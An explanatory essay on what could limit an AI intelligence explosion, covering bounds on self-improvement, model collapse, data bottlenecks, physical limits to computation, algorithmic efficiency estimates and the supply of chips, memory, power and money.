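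The programmer Matt Mahoney derived a bound on self-improvement, which Yampolskiy (2015) recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Mahoney considered a program that writes a successor better at some fixed goal, which writes a better one still, and so on. He proved that complexity grows at most in proportion to log n by the nth program. Anyone who has the first program can recreate the nth by running the chain and stopping at the right place, so the only extra information needed is the number n. After a million rewrites, that is about 20 bits, less than three typed letters.

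Together, the two results suggest that a self-improving AI can never become a much more general predictor than it was at the start, but this bound holds only for a system sealed off from outside information. When Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of self-improvement in *Is there a model for RSI?*, he excluded agents that receive outside information on how to improve, as well as random changes followed by selection under an outside test. An AI that can read a file is not sealed, and a one-megabyte photograph can contain eight million bits.

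More complexity also doesn't mean more ability. Peter de Blanc, quoted in McCabe (2008), imagined a machine that copies itself and raises the model number on each copy by one. The copies' complexity must eventually increase, because there are only finitely many short programs, but no copy is better at anything. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* notes that adding random bits to a mind would also increase its complexity.

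Ability can increase enormously while complexity hardly changes. The LessWrong commenter points out that AlphaZero after one practice game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have almost the same complexity, because the programs that produce them differ only in the number of games. The second would play Go far better. *Complexity and Intelligence* gives an extreme example. If the laws of physics fit into about 500 bits, a 500-bit program with unlimited memory and time could simulate a whole universe, including every civilisation in it and all their mathematics.

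So Mahoney's bound restricts what a sealed AI could learn about particular facts in the outside world, such as where the coin landed, but it places almost no practical limit on how good the AI could become at mathematics or programming.

### Training on a model's own output

Self-improvement without new data or experiments can also stop for more ordinary reasons. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. If it were run on its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, and soon it could make no further improvements.

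*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 recent papers on self-improvement and collects several arguments that it must fail without an outside signal. In one of the papers, Chien-Ping Lu uses computability theory to argue that a system can't revise itself into a higher class of machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can. But, as with NP-hard problems, a machine doesn't have to escape such a limit to outdo people.

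In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on text written by earlier models lose the rare cases and then degenerate, which researchers call model collapse. Zenil and colleagues explain that there is no reason to expect this training to produce improvement, because a new model that learns only to imitate the old one can at best be identical to it.

In practice, a model trained on another model's output will usually be worse than that model, because it learns from a limited sample. Suppose each model writes 1,000 words and the next learns its word frequencies from them. A word that should appear once in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all, and once it is missing, no later model can recover it. Diversity, measured as the chance that two randomly chosen words differ, falls on average by a thousandth of its value each generation, so about 63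 per cent of it is lost after 1,000 generations. Zenil and colleagues stress that this describes pure copying and not the training of neural networks in general.

Mixing in real data from outside the model can prevent the decline, even if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. Chen, Wang and Qu report that Hector Zenil claimed in January 2026 that a model must degenerate in that case, but he and his co-authors now consider the claim too strong. Suppose that outside data make up a half of the first generation's training data, a third of the second's, a quarter of the third's, and so on. After 99 generations the outside share is down to 1 per cent, but only 1 per cent of the original error remains, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The outcome depends on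 the total correction over time. The samples must also grow fast enough to keep random noise from overwhelming that correction.

The outside signal can come from an automatic check instead of data that people produced. A chess program can generate all its own games because the rules decide who has won. Similarly, a proof checker can reject a bad proof however confident its author is, and a stopwatch can show whether new code runs faster. Chen, Wang and Qu find that self-improvement has worked best with strict checks such as these, less well with AI judges, and worst when a model relies on its own confidence. In one experiment they describe, models from three providers criticised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent, but the models made progress again when a single check was added in the third round.

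AI systems can sometimes notice when a signal has become unreliable. The survey describes a system that spent several weeks retraining a language model without human help. Internal test scores were reaching record highs while results on an external test stayed flat, so the system began to count a high internal score against a candidate.

The impossibility arguments therefore rule out a process that no AI company needs to use. Every time a company trains a model and measures its performance, it learns something that wasn't already in its data. Chen, Wang and Qu make the same point, and add that none of the results limits what AI can achieve with continued human direction and that nobody knows how little outside signal is enough. The answer probably differs a lot between programming, where tests are quick, and running a company, where results may take years.

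### Practice that nobody has recorded

Reed thinks most work is more like running a company. In *The Goodhart Singularity* he accepts that AI may take over AI research, but argues that superintelligence in other fields won't quickly follow. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise on. He thinks they can't simulate the data either, so they will have to collect it slowly by using AI throughout the economy.

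Reed distinguishes a record of a task from writing about it. The internet contains an enormous amount of program code, which is the finished work itself, but for most other jobs it contains descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to today's level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He says most tasks are now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

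The usual answer is that AI will become more sample-efficient, meaning it will need less data to reach a given level of skill. Human learning shows that this is possible. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what Waymo needed to train its cars. Reed replies that even an enormous gain in efficiency is useless if there is no relevant data.

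He gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. The first is that an AI in a data centre couldn't tell whether it was really improving. On a popular programming test, maintainers of the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The second reason, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want often becomes known only when they choose, so there is nothing to copy into a simulation beforehand.

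Reed also describes playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and by about the fifth minute it no longer fits the game. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a player can change the plan during the game, like the executive who revises a strategy every month. But an AI would still need practice to learn how to respond.

His argument is most convincing for jobs such as negotiation and politics, where success depends on how particular people react. It is less convincing for AI research, because AI companies do that work themselves and can record as much of it as they like. Reed told Transformer that the need for data would slow progress here too, because AI research includes skills such as judging which ideas are promising, running huge computing clusters and making the chips. He expects that if every employee of the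 chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each step, the recording would take months and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. He thinks many such delays would together add several years.

Companies already face a smaller version of the problem. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI models. He told Transformer that few experts are good enough to design the tasks, and that building environments too quickly would just produce "slop".

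### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, answers objections of this kind in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026), which discusses four possible bottlenecks.

The first objection is that AI would need millions of examples of every job. Davidson replies that this is true only of today's learning methods. He expects AI to take over AI research first and then invent a method that learns at least as efficiently as people do. After that, a thousand people could record their work for four months and give the AI more than 300 years of experience of a job.

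Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could invent such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Davidson replies by distinguishing a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method worked for both games. Engineers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved among hunter-gatherers and can learn string theory. AI researchers could also test for transfer by developing a method on mathematics and programming, trying it on World of Warcraft, accounting software and a few physical tasks, and keeping only what works on all of them.

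This is a good answer to whether the method would transfer, although Davidson's examples are all successes. But a method that transfers still needs something to learn from. AlphaZero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, which a computer can play quickly and score perfectly, whereas a company can't go through millions of mergers. If Davidson is right, an AI would need only as much practice as a human apprentice, but somebody would still have to provide it. Davidson accepts this, and expects some firms to refuse to share their data because it protects them from competitors. He thinks most will agree if the AI they help to train works only for them, or will have to agree once a rival has.

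The second bottleneck is training data, which have grown exponentially and can't keep doing so. Davidson replies that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Some improvements work only at large scale, but he counts that as a shortage of computing power.

The third concerns data quality. AI companies now pay experts such as former investment bankers to demonstrate their work, and they build exercises from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it can no longer improve by copying them and will have to create better examples than any that exist. Davidson considers this possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. But he admits that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data.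 If so, forecasts that extend the trend, including his own, have been too aggressive. Reed suspects that better data explain most of the progress.

The fourth is what Davidson calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. The original paper alone would not have been enough. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. The AI might therefore match human researchers on established techniques but do worse on the ones it has just invented. It could write the missing material itself, but that would take time and computing power. If it avoided unfamiliar techniques instead, it would miss some of the best ones.

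Davidson concludes that these problems will slow an intelligence explosion driven by software but won't stop it from accelerating. He would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the stage before it, and says a lack of data might significantly delay when AI can do AI research without people.

### Is the handicap equal at every stage?

Davidson's conclusion depends on how the handicap changes over time. In his summary he assumes it is the same at every stage. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, steps that were getting shorter still get shorter. In the longer discussion he describes a milder, one-time slowdown, when the AI passes the best human data or learns to master new ideas without a library. Neither version would stop the acceleration, but other patterns could.

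Suppose that with no shortage of data, the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The table gives each step's length in months under different handicaps. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 68 |
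| Every step takes three months longer | 15 | 12 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 75 |
| Times multiplied by 1.5, then 1.5², then 1.5³ and so on | 18 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 52 | 324 |

In the last row the process slows, and ten steps take 27 years. With these numbers, acceleration ends if the multiplier grows by more than a third at each step. If each step were only 5 per cent shorter than the last, growth of a little over 5 per cent would end it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* put the chance of acceleration at only 60 per cent, so a growing multiplier could easily change whether the process accelerates.

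There is reason to expect the paradigm tax to shrink. Davidson points out that it disappears once an AI can learn a new idea from a short description, as a good human researcher does. The data-quality problem might get worse, because human experts can check the early steps but may be unable to follow the later ones. This hardly matters for mathematics and code, which a computer can check, but it matters more for deciding which research is worth doing. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a test in which twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated. The models were consistently too optimistic. This handicap will grow if research comes to depend more on such judgements as the easy gains run out, unless AI's judgement improves along with its other skills. Davidson's assumption is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it.

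In the third row, each step is still shorter than the one before, but none can take less than three months, just as faster thinking couldn't shorten the time cells take to grow.

### Experiments that cannot be hurried

Physical experiments often impose a fixed delay. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved those two days. The American regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled.

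The main trial began on 27 July with about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. Each volunteer had two injections 28 days apart, and the researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second. No illness in the first six weeks could therefore count. After that the researchers had to wait for people to fall ill. By late November, 196 had fallen ill, 185 of them in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group.

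Money could have shortened part of this. With 60,000 volunteers, cases would have built up about twice as fast. But the six weeks would have stayed the same, and however many volunteers there were, nobody could have known in 2020 whether protection would last two years.

The two-day design also depended on more than reasoning. It was fast because scientists had already spent years experimenting on related coronaviruses and had learned how to keep the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise.

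Greater intelligence would help much more in choosing what to test. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised that to one in two, developers would need to test an average of two candidates per success instead of ten, even if every trial took just as long. AI could also design trials that answer several questions at once.

According to Transformer, both sides of the dispute mostly agree that experiments that must be done in sequence will delay AI's effects on the world. These delays affect medicine more than AI research, where most experiments run on computers and the main constraint is the supply of computing power. Transformer's example is that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Researchers could finish sooner if they found something in the blood that changes within months and reliably predicts a long life. To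 show that it predicts lifespan, they would need to follow people for decades or find an old study that stored the right blood samples and kept track of the donors.

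## How far computers and algorithms are from their physical limits

More computing power cannot shorten a 60-year study of ageing, but it usually helps AI research, which happens mostly on computers. Physics limits how much computation is possible with a given amount of energy, matter or time. How much these limits matter for a self-improving AI depends on how far today's computers are from them.

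### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0 whether it was a 0 or a 1, so that nobody can tell afterwards which it was. The minimum is

E = k × T × ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, would pay for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

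Cooling a chip in room-temperature surroundings does not lower the minimum total energy per erasure. An erasure at 3 kelvin needs only a hundredth as much energy as one at room temperature, but even the best possible refrigerator uses 99 joules to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin up to room temperature, which cancels the saving. Running a chip cold saves energy only where the surroundings are cold too, as in deep space.

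Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts Landauer's figure into a limit for AI chips. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases 8 bits, and Forethought estimates that the intermediate steps erase about two more. At ten bits per operation, a chip could do at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³, so they used roughly three million times the minimum energy. A 1,000-watt chip with that efficiency does 10¹⁶ operations a second, which would take 0.3 milliwatts at Landauer's limit.

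The gap is probably smaller for any machine that works like today's chips. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has several hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. If each operation requires 500 erasures, the room for improvement shrinks to about 70,000-fold.

Thermal noise further limits how much energy efficiency can improve. A chip holds a bit in place with an energy barrier, and random thermal motion carries the bit over a barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) per attempt. A barrier of only kT ln 2 would fail half the time. To fail only once in 10²⁰ attempts, the barrier must be 66 times higher. If the chip loses that energy as heat at each step, as today's chips do, efficiency can improve only about a thousandfold.

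### What silicon can still gain

In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated a nearer limit for conventional silicon chips, at about 200 times the energy efficiency of chips at the time. They added up the energy a chip loses in switching its transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current through transistors that are supposed to be off. Forethought uses their figure for the progress possible within the current technology.

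If the efficiency of conventional chips doubles every two years, they would achieve the remaining 200-fold gain in about 15 years and reach their limit in the late 2030s. Further gains would need a different kind of device.

Reversible computing is the known way around Landauer's bound, which applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0. Three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that output and the gate has destroyed information. A reversible version keeps both inputs and writes the answer onto a third bit that starts as 0. Applying the gate again returns the third bit to 0 without erasing anything.

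In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible steps. It keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs all the steps backwards, which clears the intermediate results. This takes about twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory.

Reversible circuits still lose some energy, but less the more slowly they run. In a typical design, halving the speed halves the energy per operation, which cuts each chip's power use to a quarter. The same power supply can then run four times as many chips, which together do twice as many operations per second. Reversible computing therefore saves electricity but needs more chips, which is a poor trade while chips cost AI companies much more than the electricity to run them. It may become a better trade if conventional chips stop improving.

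### Matter and the speed of light

Landauer's bound concerns the energy a computer uses up, but other bounds limit its speed according to the energy it contains, including the energy in its mass. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum theory and calculated that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used a theorem about how fast a quantum system can change from one distinct state to another. His bound is 4E/h operations a second for a system with energy E, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram.

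Both calculations assume that the machine uses its entire mass as energy for computing. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be a ball of radiation and particles at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build or contain one. A chip that does 10¹⁶ operations a second is more than 34 orders of magnitude below his bound, but we can infer almost nothing from this gap about what engineers could achieve.

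The speed of light also limits computers. Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a chip that ticks three billion times a second can't send a signal further than 10 centimetres in one tick. A bigger computer can hold more processors, but signals take longer to cross it. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that an elephant's brain is five million times larger than a honeybee's, and that signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. This is about what geometry predicts, since width grows with the cube root of volume, and the cube root of five million is 171.

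Signal speed limits the size of computers much less than the size of brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so crossing a human brain takes at least one or two thousandths of a second. Light travels 450 kilometres in 1.5 thousandths of a second, so a computer the size of a small country could pass a signal from end to end about as fast as a brain can. Delay would slow a single train of thought in a machine that large, but it would hardly affect thousands of copies of an AI working on separate problems.

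### The same ability from less calculation

An AI can also improve by getting more out of each operation, and the human brain shows that current methods have room to do so. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. At the lower rate, it does about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. A chip that does 10¹³ operations per joule would use 10¹¹ joules to do that many. A whole person uses about the same amount of energy over 30 years, based on the figure of about 100 watts in *Won’t we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*

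So chips are already roughly level with people in energy per operation, or about ten times worse if the higher estimate is right. The big difference is in how many operations learning takes. Forethought's paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion assumes that training the first AI able to do all the work of AI researchers will take 10²⁸ operations, 10,000 times as many as a human uses in a lifetime. Both numbers are uncertain, so the paper gives a range of 100 to a million times.

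Human learning isn't the limit either. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it and guesses how much each might add.

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts | 3 to 100 times |
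| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share their internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses together gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ones gives about 9 × 10¹³, a range of four to fourteen factors of ten. Forethought suspected that fourteen was too high and that some of the gains overlap, so it lowered the top of the range to ten. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to six to sixteen factors of ten. In an earlier research note, which started from a larger training run, Forethought settled on about twelve.

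Forethought describes much of this as guesswork, and the errors multiply. If each of the seven factors is three times too high, the product is more than 2,000 times too high. There is little historical evidence for the upper end. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about a hundredfold in three years, and Forethought found no examples of much bigger gains over any period.

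In Forethought's figures, a gain of eleven factors of ten means that a training run of 10²⁸ operations could produce an AI as capable as one trained today with 10³⁹. It doesn't mean that an AI that takes 10²⁸ operations to train today could be trained with 10¹⁷, which one modern chip could finish in ten seconds. The minimum compute needed for a fixed ability is a separate question, and it may be much closer to the amount used today. Forethought says that no software will ever make a basic calculator think like a top expert.

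### The honeybee objection

The first row of the table has by far the widest range, and it is based on a rule about language models. In 2022 DeepMind trained several hundred models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. It found that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of text for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and used the results to build a model called Chinchilla.

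Forethought applied the Chinchilla rule to the brain. It counted the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, as parameters, and assumed the brain receives one piece of data per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ pieces in total. Under the rule, a network of that size should have two million times more data. A much smaller network with more data should perform equally well, and Besiroglu calculated that it would need about 30,000 times less training compute.

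James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, disputed this estimate in the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026). The extrapolation implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, which is an implausible design for a great scientist.

Another reason for doubt is that DeepMind fitted its rule to models that predict text, all of them much smaller than the brain and much less short of data. The result also depends on what counts as a piece of data. The eyes alone send the brain roughly ten million bits a second. If each second of experience counted as two million pieces of data instead of one, the brain would have as much data as the rule recommends, and this source of improvement would disappear.

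Dropping the first row to meet Tillman's objection lowers Forethought's total by only about a factor of ten. The other six rows still multiply to between about 700 and 900,000,000, or three to nine factors of ten above human learning, compared with the four to ten that Forethought used. Those six may overlap too.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

Even with unlimited computing power, intelligence might have a maximum. Hutter, a computer scientist, had earlier worked with Shane Legg to formally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition gives each agent a score between 0 and 1, based on its average performance across all environments a computer could simulate, with simpler ones counting more.

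A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that might be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs infinite computation, so no real computer can run it, but its score is an upper bound on intelligence in this sense. Hutter writes that, at face value, this bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

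Hutter then gives reasons to doubt that conclusion. In a world that consisted only of chess, the best strategy would be to search every line of play to the end of the game. No feasible computer could do this, so programs would keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Whether their progress looked like an explosion would depend partly on the scale. If a program's score is I, it could be reported as 1/(1 − I) instead. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would then become 10, 100 and 1,000, although the programs played no differently. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but adds that the real world is vastly richer and that tiny differences near the top might decide who survives or holds power.

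The bound would matter in practice only if people were already close to it. Hutter doubts that they are, since dogs are cleverer than worms, people are cleverer than dogs, and nothing suggests that the series ends with us. But in 2012 he could not rule it out, noting that behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to suit the person's actual goals. Nobody can settle the matter by calculating the scores, which are uncomputable and depend on the programming language used to judge how simple an environment is. Evidence from particular fields is more useful. Chess programs now play far better than any person, and Claude helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years. People were clearly well below the maximum in those two fields, though this doesn't show how much room there is in others.

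### Capped power and runaway growth

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when self-improvement could make capability infinite within a finite time. Suppose that capability I grows at the rate

dI/dt = a × I^p.

If p is greater than 1, I becomes infinite at time T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)), where I₀ is its starting value. For example, if I₀ is 1, a is 1 per year and p is 2, capability follows the curve 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite after one year. If p is 1 or less, capability never becomes infinite.

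The framework then adds physical caps. A data centre's power supply and temperature limit how many bits it can erase per second, by Landauer's formula, and its memory and network connections limit how fast information can flow. Together these put an upper bound on growth:

dI/dt ≤ φ × Φ(I).

Here φ is the rate the hardware allows, and Φ(I) is how much existing capability multiplies the effect of each unit of processing. Jafari and his co-authors prove that capability can't become infinite in finite time if φ stays finite and Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I.

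The theorem depends heavily on the second condition. If Φ(I) grew like I², it would not apply, however strictly an operator capped the power. The theorem rules out only infinite intelligence, which few people expect, and still permits extremely fast growth. If Φ(I) equals I and φ is 5 per year, capability can multiply by about 148 every year without ever becoming infinite.

### What a distant ceiling means for the coming decades

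Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, combine the estimates for software and chip design, about twelve and six factors of ten, for a total of eighteen. They estimate that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that relationship holds, eighteen factors of ten would be enough for six more steps of that size, even without more power plants and chip factories.

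Davidson and his co-authors estimate that algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year. At that rate, given Forethought's range of six to sixteen factors of ten, progress would reach these limits 13 to 34 years after the arrival of AI that can do all AI research. The fastest pace Davidson and his co-authors consider conceivable is a doubling of effective compute every day, which would cover twelve factors of ten in 40 days. They present this as a theoretical extreme, because training a new model took about three months when they wrote.

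On these figures, the limit of conventional silicon could slow progress in the late 2030s, and the limit on algorithms might do so then or much later. The bounds of Landauer, Bremermann and Lloyd are very unlikely to stop progress sooner. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had listed physical limits among his reasons for doubting runaway progress. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that the limits may be so far beyond anything people can reach that progress would still look like an explosion.

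But progress towards a distant limit may still be slow. Yampolskiy also notes that returns can keep diminishing while their total grows without limit. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on eventually exceeds any number, but it takes about 272 million terms to pass 20. An AI whose successive improvements followed that pattern could keep improving without limit, but its progress would become so slow that it would seem to have stopped.

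A ceiling can also slow progress long before anyone reaches it. Forethought's model assumes that research becomes steadily less productive as software approaches its limit. With the model's median values, progress speeds up for only about the first sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in doublings, and slows for the rest.

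## How fast chips, power and money can be supplied

Physics allows far more computing than anyone has today, but a company that wants more has to raise money, buy chips from factories with limited output, build a data center and find the electricity to run it. These limits mostly affect the speed of progress, and some are much tighter than others.

### From money to working chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers three of the scarce components in an AI chip. Logic circuits do the calculating, stacks of high-bandwidth memory feed them data, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic circuits and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

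| Stage | Rough lead time | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Months | Available to the leading AI companies |
| Logic | Years for a new factory | Tight, and likely to get tighter |
| High-bandwidth memory | Years for a new factory | The tightest stage |
| Packaging | About a year to ease a shortage | Tight |
| Data centre | Under two years from empty land | Fast, given a site with power |
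| Installing the chips | Weeks to three months | A minor delay |
| Grid connection | Often years, depending on the place | Finished connections are scarce |

Companies work on several stages at once, so the total delay is closer to the longest lead time than to the sum of all the lead times.

Memory is the tightest stage of AI chip production. In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took almost the entire world supply of high-bandwidth memory but used only about 11 per cent of the most advanced logic. They can get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but high-bandwidth memory has few other buyers to outbid.

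Manufacturers can switch from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, but the high-bandwidth kind uses three to four times as many wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. The newsletter article *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports a forecast that the price of high-bandwidth memory will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. That would raise the cost of the 288 gigabytes on one of Nvidia's B300 chips from about $3,800 to about $8,500. The switch also leaves less ordinary memory for everyone else. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) blames tight memory supply for soaring prices of graphics chips.

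Higher prices don't quickly increase the supply of memory chips, because new factories take time to build. Intel's chief executive said in November that memory cost six or seven times as much as before and that buyers might not get any even at that price, according to *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin* (Sean, 2026). Micron's first new factory in Idaho won't start processing wafers until around mid-2027. Manufacturers also have reason to be cautious, since a factory ordered during a shortage may open during a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises this risk of overcapacity. Some customers have reportedly offered to take on part of the risk by paying for SK Hynix's new production lines.

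More memory would help only until something else ran short. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that TSMC's capacity for both packaging and advanced logic was still tight. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* describes technology companies competing fiercely for capacity on that process. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

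The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI allows about 150 days between a finished roof and the first working computers when it estimates construction times. Electricity is harder to arrange than construction. Where the grid is crowded, a large new customer can wait several years for a connection, so some developers have installed gas turbines on the site instead.

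### Whether money runs out

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic paid for one expansion. In November 2025, when its sales were running below $9 billion a year, Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of loans for the project.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into service, covers most of the lenders' losses. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5 per cent on a smaller, unguaranteed part that is repaid last. The remaining $15.2 billion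 pays for five data centres. Anthropic's partners spread the work over several developers because sites with a finished power connection and permits are much harder to find than land alone.

Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But the technology news site The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital as the main bottleneck. These companies rent out computing power and have to borrow heavily to do so, often without a guarantor like Broadcom. Both accounts may be right about the companies they describe.

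Money could still become a limit for the industry as a whole. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The biggest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 per cent a year. Three more years at that rate would bring total spending to $4.9 trillion a year, and lenders would then need evidence that AI was making the whole economy grow faster.

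### Growth in compute and electricity use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit. Epoch AI's more recent figures show that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they could be due to chance or to a lull before Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

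The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. One reason is that the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do forever. If Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20 per cent of the world's compute, and quadruple theirs every year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and pass 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's stock.

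Epoch AI calculates that to keep up fourfold growth from then on, the world would have to more than double its AI spending every year, even with chips becoming better value. But it doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly. If the world has 20 million chips and makes another 10 million each year, the stock still grows by 50 per cent in the first year, 33 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third.

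AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. A one-gigawatt site running at full power would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares such a site to around a million American homes. Since 2024, the records for computing capacity and power at a single site have doubled every seven and ten months respectively. These rates imply that record-setting sites get roughly 40 per cent more computing from each watt every year, based on the chips' specifications.

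### If the growth of compute halved

The table shows how a slowdown in supply would change the time needed for another thousandfold increase in effective compute, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It assumes that algorithms still improve threefold a year and that, before any slowdown, training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate that Davidson and colleagues use. If the growth of compute halves, meaning that each doubling takes twice as long, 4.2-fold a year becomes about 2.05-fold.

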